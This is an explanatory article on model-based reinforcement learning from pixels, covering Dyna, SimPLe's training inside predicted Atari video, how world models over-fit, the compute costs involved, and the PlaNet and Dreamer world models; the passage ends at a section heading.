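# Model-based reinforcement learning from pixels: learning inside a predicted environment, and how it over-fits

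## What does it mean to learn a task by predicting what comes next on the screen?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of it. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to. If it observes the task only through images, from a video game or a robot's camera, it predicts the next image, or a compressed description of it, together with the reward. The network that makes these predictions is called a world model, and the agent can practise on the predictions instead of the real task.

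Researchers are interested in the method mostly because other methods can need so much real experience. People can learn an Atari game in minutes. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* that some of the best learning programs of the late 2010s needed tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, the equivalent of several weeks of play. That is a nuisance in a game emulator, which runs much faster than real time, but it would put weeks of wear on a robot.

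The Atari game Pong is simple enough to illustrate the main ideas. The agent moves the paddle on the right side of the screen, the game's built-in opponent moves the one on the left, and the first to reach 21 points wins, as *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes. Researchers usually report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so a Pong score runs from −21 (every point lost) to 21.

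### Pong as a decision problem

The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state is the content of the console's memory, which includes the ball's position and velocity. The actions are the joystick moves, and the reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise.

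The agent gets an observation, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, rather than the full state. A single frame with the ball in mid-court doesn't show whether the ball is coming or going, and the right move for the paddle depends on which it is. The usual remedy is to stack the last four frames into one input, so that the change of position between frames reveals direction and speed. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) did this for DQN, the first deep network to learn control policies directly from raw screen images, and Kaiser and colleagues kept the practice. Four frames are enough for a ball in flight, but not for anything that depends on events further back.

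A policy is the rule that maps what the agent perceives to an action, or to a probability for each action. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well things go from a given moment onward, and that measure is the return, the sum of later rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Atari agents typically choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. A point that arrives two seconds, or 30 decisions, after the next reward therefore counts for 0.74 of a point if γ is 0.99, but only 0.21 if γ is 0.95.

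The value function gives the return to expect, on average, from a given state under a given policy. It matters because in Pong the reward comes late. The stroke that wins a rally earns nothing at the moment of contact; the point arrives when the ball passes the opponent. A good value function already rates the situation just after the stroke as better than the one before, so the agent can learn from the stroke without waiting. What makes such a function learnable is a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which for the best possible play reads

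Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value Q of taking action a in state s equals the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. An algorithm can start with a poor estimate of Q and repeatedly move it towards this sum.

DQN does this with real play alone. Mnih and colleagues call it model-free because it solves the task from samples of the emulator, without building an estimate of the emulator. Two later model-free algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and Rainbow, are the usual comparisons. PPO adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. Rainbow combines several improvements to how DQN learns action values.

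Model-free agents can also reuse experience. DQN keeps a replay buffer of past transitions (what the agent perceived, what it did, and what reward and image followed) and trains repeatedly on random samples from it. But if the paddle went down and missed the ball, the buffer contains no record of what would have happened had it gone up. A world model can predict that outcome, though perhaps wrongly, and this is the advantage a model-based agent has over a model-free one with a replay buffer.

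The term "world model" has come to be used loosely. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a world model is a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor. The broad sense also includes general-purpose simulators and, in some accounts, large video generators. The narrow sense applies to learning to play Pong. The survey adds that when observations are incomplete, the model must infer a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation, from the history of observations and actions.

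### Two ways to use a model

An agent with a decent model of Pong can use it to choose each move, which is called decision-time planning. It can predict the results of "up, up, stay" and "down, down, stay", see which sequence ends with the ball returned, and play the first action of that sequence. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as examples MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari, and PlaNet, a forerunner of the Dreamer agents.

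Alternatively, the agent can use the model between games. It runs its policy inside the model's predictions to produce imagined rollouts, then improves the policy on them with an ordinary model-free algorithm. When the real game resumes, the policy chooses actions immediately, without consulting the model. Textbooks call this background planning, though "imagination training" is more descriptive.

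Murphy notes in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that decision-time planning is much slower but lets one train a model on data without rewards and then use it to pursue any goal. The same Pong model could serve an agent that tries to win and one that tries to keep the rally going as long as possible. A policy trained in imagination has one goal built in and must be retrained for a new one. Alver and Precup (2022) compared the performance of the two approaches in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Background planning did better in the classical, simple versions, but in modern versions decision-time planning could match or beat it, both when an agent learns and plans together and when it transfers to a new task. Their comparison concerned tasks that demand fast responses, so the slowness of planning at each move does not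 necessarily rule it out.

Training in imagination usually follows a loop:

1. The current policy, random at the start, plays the real game for a while, and the agent stores the images, actions and rewards in the replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on the buffer until it predicts the next image and reward reasonably well.
3. The agent picks a starting situation from the buffer and lets the policy play on from there inside the model.
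4. A model-free algorithm updates the policy on the predicted rewards.
5. The improved policy goes back to the real game, and the loop starts again.

Step 5 is essential for most tasks. Kaiser and colleagues report that a random Pong player scores −20.4, which means it wins about one point every two games. A model trained only on such play would have almost no data on long rallies, which a policy that had learned to return the ball would immediately produce. Murphy gives this as the reason for interleaving the two kinds of learning, since the policy determines which data are collected, and each improvement in play therefore provides the data now needed to train the model.

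### From a maze to the Atari screen

The loop goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward only at the goal. For every real step, the program took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps in its learned model. With 100, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without the model, the program learns only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and one move further back on each later trip. With the model, it can use the hypothetical steps to learn earlier moves without waiting for another trip, and halfway through the second trip it already had sensible moves for much of the route.

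Sutton also changed the maze mid-experiment. When he blocked the learned path and opened a longer one, the two variants based on Q-learning found the detour, while the older variant got stuck. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path intact, the only variant to find it was the one that got a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time. The others' models did not include the shortcut, and since the old route still worked, nothing they experienced contradicted those models. A model error that leads the agent into a wall tends to correct itself, but one that keeps the agent away from something good can last indefinitely unless someone builds in a reason to explore.

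Sutton's later summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned models as "ofttimes incorrect" and presents Dyna as designed to plan with them anyway. Still, the maze had 54 cells and the program knew exactly which one it was in, so a table could hold the entire model, whereas an Atari screen can show far too many different images to list in a table.

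Deep networks made prediction on that scale practical. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes a network trained on about 500,000 frames per game, recorded from a DQN player that made 30 per cent of its moves at random. The network compressed recent frames into a code, combined the code with the chosen action by multiplication, and expanded the result into the next frame. When its predictions were fed back in as input, it produced realistic video for around 100 steps in some games. A comparison network that did not receive the action could follow the other objects but lost track of the one the player controlled, which is the one that matters for learning to act.

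Two of the network's weaknesses matter for Pong. It had trouble with small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders, because training penalised the average error over all pixels and a missing bullet hardly changes that average. Pong's ball is also only a few pixels, and the whole game depends on it. The version that took four stacked frames as input also failed to predict when the Space Invaders enemies would move, because they stand still for more than four frames.

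Oh and colleagues showed that a trained DQN player could keep playing for a time on predicted frames instead of the emulator's, and that the predictions could guide exploration. They did not train a player inside the predictions, and their network did not predict the rewards such training needs. Ha and Schmidhuber completed the full loop once in 2018, in two environments simple enough for random play to supply the data. The following year, Kaiser and colleagues presented SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), which repeats the loop 15 times and trains its policy with PPO inside predicted Atari video. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trace the same line of work from Dyna to the current Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 agents, and define the approach as updating the policy without contact with the real environment during the update.

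### Two hours of play, and how to score them

SimPLe's evaluation became a standard benchmark, Atari 100k, which gives the agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. Each interaction lasts four frames, so the agent plays 400,000 frames per game, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second, usually rounded to two hours. This limit covers only real play. SimPLe's policy took another 15.2 million steps per game in its predicted environment, which the benchmark doesn't count. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random within the limit. Games on which both failed to do so are missing, so results on Atari 100k probably make the field's methods look somewhat better than they are.

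Raw scores differ wildly between games, from tens in Pong to tens of thousands in Crazy Climber, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score, in the form that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives for DQN, is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. In Pong, Kaiser and colleagues report 12.8 for SimPLe, −20.4 for random play and 15.0 for an average human. SimPLe's normalised score is therefore (12.8 + 20.4) / (15.0 + 20.4) = 33.2 / 35.4, or about 0.94. With the same amount of real play, Rainbow scored −19.5, which normalises to 0.03, and PPO scored −20.5, slightly below random play.

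The score of 0.94, slightly below the human reference, is an average over five training runs. The median run scored 20.7, close to a perfect game, so at least three of the five runs produced a player well above the human reference, and poor results in the rest lowered the mean. Averages across games can also mislead. SimPLe's normalised score is 1.94 in Crazy Climber and almost zero in Private Eye, so a few high scores can greatly raise the mean, and papers usually report the median beside it. Normalised scores also depend on the choice of human reference. Google Research used a professional games tester, while Kaiser and colleagues used an average human score from another paper, and scores based on different references are not strictly comparable.

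### Three things called over-fitting

In ordinary machine learning, a network over-fits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. In model-based reinforcement learning, "over-fitting" covers three separate failures.

A world model over-fits when it predicts its training data well but new experience badly. A Pong model trained on a few hundred rallies may reproduce each of them exactly and still mispredict the path of a ball that leaves the paddle at an angle that didn't occur in those rallies.

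A policy over-fits the model when it learns behaviour that earns reward only because the model is wrong, which is called model exploitation. Kaiser and colleagues saw the ball in their predicted Pong occasionally split in two, which did little harm. If the predicted opponent had frozen whenever the agent's paddle sat in a corner, training inside the model would have rewarded the agent for sitting there, and the real opponent would have won every point.

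An agent over-fits its environment when it masters one fixed version of a task but fails on a slightly different one. This can happen even when every prediction is correct, and model-free agents are just as prone to it. Mnih and colleagues mention an evolutionary method that trained game-playing strategies repeatedly on identical sequences of an Atari game. The strategies learned to exploit design flaws in several of the games. Those flaws were real features of the emulator, so a perfect world model would have reproduced them.

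## How does SimPLe train a player inside predicted video?

SimPLe runs the loop of real play, model training and imagined practice on a fixed schedule. An untrained policy first plays 6,400 interactions of the real game to provide the world model's first training data. The loop then runs 15 times, and each pass adds 6,400 interactions played by the latest policy. The total is 16 × 6,400 = 102,400 interactions, or 114 minutes of play. The "100k" in Atari 100k is this number of interactions, rounded down.

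In the first pass Kaiser and colleagues train the world model for 45,000 updates, and in each later pass for 15,000. The later passes can be shorter because the model already knows part of how the game works and only has to learn the situations that the better policy has newly reached. The policy then practises inside the model. Sixteen copies of it play in parallel for 50 steps each, PPO updates the policy on the results, and this repeats 1,000 times:

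16 × 50 × 1,000 = 800,000 imagined steps

Passes 8 and 12 have twice as many repetitions and the last pass has three times as many, so the 15 passes contain as much practice as 19 ordinary ones. The total is 19 × 800,000 = 15.2 million steps, or about 148 imagined steps for every real one. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) gives the same total. At 15 decisions a second, the agent gets nearly twelve days of continuous practice from less than two hours of real play. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from predicted video. PPO also trains directly on the real interactions, but there are so few of them by comparison that Kaiser and colleagues call their effect on the policy negligible.

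### From four frames and an action to the next frame

The world model is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. It takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 105 by 80 pixels, and the agent's chosen action. The network's encoder compresses the frames, and its decoder expands the result into the predicted next frame. Direct links between the encoder and decoder let fine detail bypass the compression.

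The model turns the agent's action into a list of numbers and multiplies the image features by them, much as the earlier network of Oh and colleagues did, but here at every layer of the decoder. The same four frames of Pong therefore lead to different predicted pictures depending on whether the agent pushes the joystick up or down.

For each colour channel of each pixel, the model outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible intensities, using a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Kaiser and colleagues also tried a simpler output of one number per channel. If the ball might cover a given pixel, the single number with the lowest average error lies between the ball's intensity and the background's, which produces a grey smear. A probability distribution can represent the two possibilities separately.

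A second output predicts the reward. SimPLe reduces all rewards to −1, 0 or 1 during training, so the model only has to predict one of three values. This makes prediction easier and avoids special treatment for games with large scores, but the agent receives the same training reward for a target worth 500 points as for one worth 10. The published results still use the original game scores.

In *Simulated Policy Learning in Video Models*, Kaiser and Erhan (2019) argue that predicting whole frames is useful because pixels give a dense training signal. The agent only needs to know what will earn points, but the reward can be zero for long stretches, while every real step supplies 8,400 pixels to check the prediction against.

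### Bits for what the screen doesn't show

An Atari game is a deterministic program, but the last four frames don't always determine what comes next. In Kung Fu Master, once the player has beaten the current opponents, the screen shows only the player and the background. The game then sends in a new group that depends on the console's memory, which the agent can't see. Kaiser and Erhan mention a similar problem in Pong, where the model's input contains no trace of the ball once it has been off the screen for more than four frames.

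A deterministic model has to predict one outcome even when several are possible. Earlier video predictors of that kind produced a blur of all the possible movements. The softmax doesn't fix this by itself, because it treats each pixel separately. If an opponent could enter from the left or the right, the model needs some way to make all the pixels consistent with one side.

SimPLe's predictor therefore takes an extra input, a latent variable, which represents whatever the four frames don't determine. The first version used a variational autoencoder, a standard method for learning such variables. During training, another network takes the four frames and the true next frame and gives the predictor a few numbers that encode the missing information, for example that the opponent enters from the left. During imagined play there is no true next frame, so the program draws the numbers at random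 from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

This works only if the numbers in training also roughly follow that bell curve. The usual solution is to add a penalty to the training objective when they depart from it. Kaiser and colleagues found that the right weight for the penalty varied from game to game, which is impractical for a method meant to run unchanged on dozens of games. The weight also usually had to be between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth, so small that the training numbers could drift far from the bell curve. The predictor then received inputs in imagined play that were unlike any in its training, and it predicted badly.

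The final version rounds each number in the latent variable to a bit, 0 or 1. A third network, an LSTM (long short-term memory, a network that processes sequences one item at a time), learns to predict each bit from the ones before it. During imagined play, the LSTM generates the bits, so the predictor gets combinations like those it was trained on, and the latent variable doesn't have to follow a distribution chosen in advance.

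A tiny change in a number usually leaves the rounded bit unchanged, so ordinary training can't determine which way to adjust the network. SimPLe therefore skips the rounding step when it computes the adjustments. It also adds random noise before rounding and randomly drops some of the bits afterwards, which trains the predictor to handle combinations of bits that didn't appear in training.

With these bits, the model of Kung Fu Master draws sharp opponents, though not always as many as would appear in the real game. The bits also help when the environment really is random. Kaiser and colleagues repeated the training with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The model learned to account for this, and without any retuning, the final scores in most games were very similar to the earlier ones.

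Discrete variables also worked better in a later, different kind of world model. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) compared Gaussian latent variables with ones that take a limited number of separate values. The discrete ones did better on 42 of 55 Atari games and worse on 8. They did not know why, but one of their hypotheses was that a Gaussian, which has a single peak, fits poorly when several quite different images could come next, as in Kung Fu Master.

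### Getting the ball into the training signal

A few wrong pixels hardly change the average error, which is why Oh and colleagues' model failed to predict the bullets in Space Invaders. SimPLe addresses this with a small change to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For one pixel value, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct intensity. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

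Suppose the model of Pong gives the correct value a 97 per cent probability at each of the frame's 8,400 pixels, except the four that show the ball, where it gives 1 per cent. Counting one colour channel, each background pixel adds 0.03 to the loss and each ball pixel adds 4.6. The background then totals about 250 and the ball about 18. Most of the loss comes from a background that already looks correct, and training can keep reducing the loss there without improving the prediction of the ball.

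Kaiser and colleagues therefore replace the loss with

max(−ln p, 0.03)

Since −ln 0.97 is about 0.03, a pixel stops affecting training once the model gives its correct value more than 97 per cent probability. Its loss then stays fixed at 0.03 unless the probability falls below 97 per cent again. In the example, nearly all the training signal would come from the ball. The team calls this clipping crucial, based on pixel accuracy, errors in predicted rewards and how well policies trained. Their explanation about large backgrounds is a conjecture, though the arithmetic makes it plausible.

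The model's inputs also differ between training and imagined play. In ordinary training, all four input frames are real, but by the fifth step of imagined play, all four are the model's own predictions, so an error such as a slightly misplaced ball can affect the next prediction. Scheduled sampling addresses this by replacing some of the real input frames in training with the model's predictions while keeping the real next frame as the target. This trains the model to predict the correct frame from slightly wrong inputs. The share of replaced frames rises steadily and reaches 100 per cent around the middle of the first pass. Starting with real frames avoids training on the model's predictions while they are still mostly noise.

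### Fifty steps from a real frame

Even so, errors build up if the model runs for long enough. SimPLe limits this by stopping each imagined rollout after 50 steps, a little over three seconds of play, and starting a new one from a situation picked at random from the replay buffer. Training uses about 304,000 rollouts from some 100,000 real starting points, or roughly three for each. Kaiser and colleagues took the idea from Sutton's Dyna, and believed they were the first to combine such restarts with repeated passes through the loop.

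Starting rollouts at random points in the buffer also lets the agent practise any stage of the game that some earlier policy has reached, including late ones. If every rollout began at the start of the game, the agent would practise only the first three seconds.

Short rollouts have an obvious cost, since an action may pay off only after the cut-off. The stroke that wins a rally might come at step 45 and the point at step 60. For this reason SimPLe adds the value function's estimate at the last step, which stands in for all the reward that would have come later:

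R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁴⁹r₅₀ + γ⁵⁰V(s₅₀)

Here V(s₅₀) is the estimated value of the state in which the rollout stops. How much this estimate matters depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.95, γ⁵⁰ is about 0.08, and the estimate barely affects how the agent judges its first action. If γ is 0.99, γ⁵⁰ is about 0.61, and the estimate can outweigh all the rewards in the rollout. For actions near the end, the estimate matters a great deal either way. According to Kaiser and Erhan, this value function lets the agent learn about effects beyond the end of a rollout.

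Combining value estimates with restarts from real experience is risky in theory. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that in a simple version, the estimates can diverge, meaning they grow without limit. This version picks a real state from the buffer, uses the model to predict one step ahead, and adjusts the real state's value towards the predicted state's value. If the model predicts states that rarely or never occur in the buffer, training does not correct their values directly but still uses them to set the values of real states. Errors in the two sets of values can then amplify each other. Plain replay of recorded transitions, sampled uniformly, does not have this problem.

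The paper describes some ways to reduce the danger. One is to run the model for several steps, so that training also starts from the states it generates. Another is to rely more on rewards along the way and less on the value estimate. SimPLe's rollouts do both, and the paper describes SimPLe as stable enough in practice to learn impressively fast. But longer rollouts also lead to increasingly unrealistic predicted states.

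### Which of the choices mattered

To find out how much each design decision contributed, Kaiser and colleagues changed them one at a time and retrained on the 26 games, running each configuration five times. For each of seven configurations, they report the number of games in which it got the best score and the number in which it got at least the median score. With seven configurations, an average one would reach the median in about 15 games.

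The type of world model made the largest difference. The deterministic model was best in none of the 26 games and reached the median in only 7. A deterministic model with recurrent memory, which can keep information from before the last four frames, was best in 3 and reached the median in 13. This improvement fits the explanation that four frames often leave out something important. The model with discrete bits was clearly ahead of both.

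The amount of model training came second. Training the model for longer improved the results, but doing so on every game required too much compute, so the other comparisons used the shorter schedule. Some of the weaknesses in those comparisons may therefore come from under-training the model rather than from the method.

Rollout length made little difference. Rollouts of 25 steps did about as well as the standard 50, and those of 100 steps did slightly worse. The 100-step rollouts were best in no game and reached the median in 14, while the 25-step rollouts were best in 4 and reached the median in 19. The team attributes the weaker results at 100 steps to accumulating prediction errors. This is likely, since a longer rollout would otherwise give the agent more information about the consequences of its actions.

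Discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 performed comparably, with 0.95 slightly better. The paper suggests that a policy that gives less weight to the distant future is also less sensitive to errors in predicting it. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because individual runs of SimPLe vary a lot, as they did in Pong, and five runs can't reliably separate settings this close. The paper is also inconsistent about the standard setting, which it gives as 0.95 where it describes policy training and as 0.99 where it describes the comparisons.

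A separate experiment on Seaquest, a submarine game, tested the restarts by removing the random starting points and using rollouts of 1,000 steps. The results were much worse. Because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But together with the small difference between 50 and 100 steps, it suggests that the exact rollout length is unimportant as long as rollouts restart from real frames fairly often.

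Kaiser and colleagues also checked which of the 15 passes produced each run's best score. In some games a good policy appeared very early. This could be luck, because the runs varied so much, but it might also mean that more deliberate exploration could let a policy learn from even fewer interactions. They consider the repeated passes essential for games in which random play reaches only a small part of the game.

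### What the predicted games looked like

In Pong, Breakout and Freeway (a game about getting a chicken across a busy road), the model could predict almost every pixel correctly up to 50 steps ahead. The games' fixed backgrounds, few moving objects and simple rules of motion probably helped. Google released a trained model that people could play like an ordinary Atari game.

Accurate video does not guarantee good play, however. In Breakout, SimPLe averaged 16 points, halfway between random play (2) and the human reference (30), according to the comparison table in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a paper on a later Dreamer agent. A model can predict 50 steps accurately from familiar situations and still be of little help with situations the agent hasn't reached yet, or with rewards further ahead.

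Other errors did little harm because the best response to the predicted situation was still a good response to the real one. Pong's split ball was one such error, and the ball also split in Bowling. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, a bird appeared too early. A player who learns to dodge an early bird can also dodge one that arrives on time, and SimPLe scored 62,584 in that game, well above the human reference of 35,829.

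The most common serious failure was that small but important objects, such as bullets in Atlantis and Battle Zone, tended to vanish from the predicted video. An agent can't learn to dodge a shot that disappears before it arrives, or learn what its own shots do if they never reach the target. In Battle Zone, a tank game, SimPLe scored 4,031, compared with 2,360 for random play and 37,188 for the human reference. Kaiser and colleagues note that the game's imitation of three-dimensional graphics may have added to the difficulty. Loss clipping evidently did not solve the problem completely. It keeps the background from dominating the loss, but a bullet still contributes only a few pixels, and the loss doesn't weight those pixels by their importance for winning.

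Hafner and colleagues later suspected the same cause when their agent did poorly in Video Pinball, where the ball occupied a single pixel, even though it matched or beat the leading model-free methods on most games. By 2023, the Dreamer agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reached 20,300 in Battle Zone with the same amount of real play as SimPLe, so the game is not too hard for world models in general.

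Private Eye caused the opposite problem, because the whole screen changes at once when the player moves to a new scene, and the model had difficulty with such large changes. Most steps in most games alter only a small part of the picture, so a network can do well by copying the last frame and moving a few things. At a scene change there is nothing useful to copy, and the model can't predict what the next scene looks like unless the agent has already visited it.

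### The price in computation

SimPLe needs little real play but a lot of computing. Its world model has about 74 million parameters and took about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame on an Nvidia P100, a data-centre graphics processor of the time. The Atari emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, so the model was around 80 times slower than the game itself. At these speeds, the 15.2 million imagined steps take about 135 hours to generate, whereas the emulator could produce as many in less than two.

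Training the networks comes on top of that. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) puts the whole process at about 500 hours, or three weeks, for one game on a P100. On the same processor, a version of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of data took 2.1 hours, and the paper's own agent, SPR, took 4.6. Another tuned Rainbow, in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), finished within a day. SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates as this Rainbow for its policy alone, not counting the training of its world model.

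Part of the gap arises because SimPLe predicts transitions instead of replaying them. The Rainbow agent that van Hasselt and colleagues adapted for the same task learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions, about a fifth of the number of steps SimPLe imagined, and fetching a stored transition takes much less computation than generating a new one with a large network. Later comparisons cast doubt on whether SimPLe's extra computation lets it learn from less experience than a well-tuned model-free agent.

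SimPLe is therefore not a practical way to save time on Atari. Kaiser and Erhan think the method is promising for tasks where real interactions are expensive or slow, or where a person has to label the results, as in much of robotics. Atari was a test case in which they could check the results against the real game.

Later agents trained much faster. IRIS, the agent in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), also learns in imagination and took about three and a half days per game on an A100, a newer and faster processor. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* converts the training times of several agents to that processor and gives 5 days for SimPLe and 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, for Dreamer. Much of the difference comes from what the agents predict during practice. SimPLe draws every imagined frame and runs 16 games side by side. The 2020 version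 of Dreamer predicts only compressed descriptions, and Hafner and colleagues report that it can run 2,500 imagined sequences at once on a single processor.

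## How does Dreamer learn behaviour without drawing every frame?

SimPLe's policy trains on full predicted frames, and has to extract from each one the few facts that matter, such as the ball's position and direction. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and co-workers, uses a world model that compresses each real frame into a short code and predicts how the code will change. The policy trains on the predicted codes, so the model doesn't have to draw frames for it.

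Dreamer's world model comes from an earlier agent, PlaNet (Deep Planning Network). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The agent received only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

### A memory and a random draw

PlaNet's world model, a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), describes the situation at time t in two parts. The first is a memory, hₜ, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates at every step by a fixed calculation. The second is a latent variable, zₜ, which the model samples from a distribution to represent whatever the memory doesn't determine. In PlaNet the two parts total 230 numbers, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288.

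Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, write the model of the third Dreamer as six networks, where xₜ is the image, aₜ the action, and "~" means "is a random draw from":

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
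- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sequence model computes the new memory from the old state and the action. The encoder and the dynamics predictor then each give a distribution for the latent variable, but only the encoder uses the new image. The encoder's distribution is the posterior, and the dynamics predictor's is the prior. The last three networks use the finished state to predict the reward, whether the episode continues (c is 1 if it does and 0 if it has ended), and the image. PlaNet has all of these networks except the continue predictor.

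Dreamer imagines without the encoder or the decoder, so no image goes in or comes out. It starts from a real state, picks an action, updates the memory, draws the latent variable from the prior, predicts the reward, and repeats.

The model has a recurrent memory, so it isn't limited to the last four frames as SimPLe is. PlaNet's cart-and-pole task requires this memory because the camera is fixed and the cart can roll out of view.

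Hafner and colleagues also tested the deterministic and random parts of the RSSM separately. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model can represent several futures but has trouble retaining information, since it draws its whole state afresh at each step. It could in theory learn to remove the randomness from some of the draws, but training may not find that solution. The full model did best on all six tasks, and without the random part the agent didn't learn at all. The team offers two explanations, which the experiments don't separate. The initial images don't reveal the full starting state, so the tasks look random to the agent, and the noise may also favour plans that still work when things go slightly wrong.

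### The training loss, term by term

Training takes sequences of 50 steps from the replay buffer and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the following loss, summed over the steps:

−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first term measures how badly the decoder redraws the real image from the state. In PlaNet it is essentially the squared error over the pixels. Most of the learning signal comes from this term, because the state has to contain enough to redraw the scene. Small objects such as Pong's ball are again a problem, because they cover few pixels and so add little to the error. The second and third terms measure how badly the model predicts the reward and the end of the episode from the state, though PlaNet doesn't need the third.

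The fourth term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the dynamics predictor's:

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all values of q · ln(q / p)

Suppose an opponent in Kung Fu Master is about to enter from the left or the right. The dynamics predictor gives each side a probability of 0.5. The encoder receives the image, which shows the opponent on the left, so it gives "left" a probability of 1. The KL is then 1 · ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The KL therefore measures how much information the image added to what the model could already predict.

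Reducing this term moves the prior towards the posterior, which teaches the model to predict. It also moves the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from recording unpredictable details. The weight β sets how much the KL term counts relative to the other terms.

This loss trains the model to predict only one step ahead, although the agent later uses much longer chains of predictions. Hafner and colleagues devised a multi-step version, "latent overshooting", which compares predictions made from several steps back with the encoder's result. It helped some other model designs substantially but made the RSSM slightly worse, so they left it out of the final agent.

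### PlaNet searches for every action

PlaNet has no policy network. It plans each action from scratch with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

1. For each of the next 12 actions, start with a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these curves, run each through the model, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best 100 sequences and fit new bell curves to them.
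4. Do this ten times in all, then carry out the first action at the centre of its final curve.

The search starts again from scratch after each new real image. Choosing one action requires 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 predicted steps, which is practical only because no step draws a picture. If each step drew a frame at SimPLe's speed of 32 milliseconds, a single decision would take over an hour.

After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet came close to D4PG, a strong model-free agent that had trained on 100,000. It beat D4PG at making a simulated cheetah run (662 against 524, out of a possible 1,000) but did clearly worse at spinning an object with a finger (700 against 985). Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search on the true simulator instead of the learned model, and it scored 825 on the finger task. A perfect model would therefore have closed less than half of the gap to D4PG, and the rest comes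 from the planner.

The planner ignores everything beyond its 12 steps. Looking further ahead would address this but make the search harder, because there would be more sequences to consider. With the true cheetah simulator, a horizon of 6 steps was too short, about 8 was best, and much longer ones did worse. The paper suggests learning a value function to estimate the rewards beyond the horizon, and Dreamer does this.

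### An actor and a critic

In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the search with two small networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function). Both take the model's state (h and z) as input instead of an image.

The actor and critic both learn from imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The world model first processes a batch of 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each, as part of its own training. This yields 2,500 states, and one rollout starts from each. Each update of the actor and critic therefore uses 2,500 × 15 = 37,500 imagined steps. The world model stays fixed during this update, so the actor can't raise its score by changing the predictions.

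In real play, the encoder processes each new image and the actor picks an action without search. Training took about 3 hours per million simulator steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

### The lambda-return by hand

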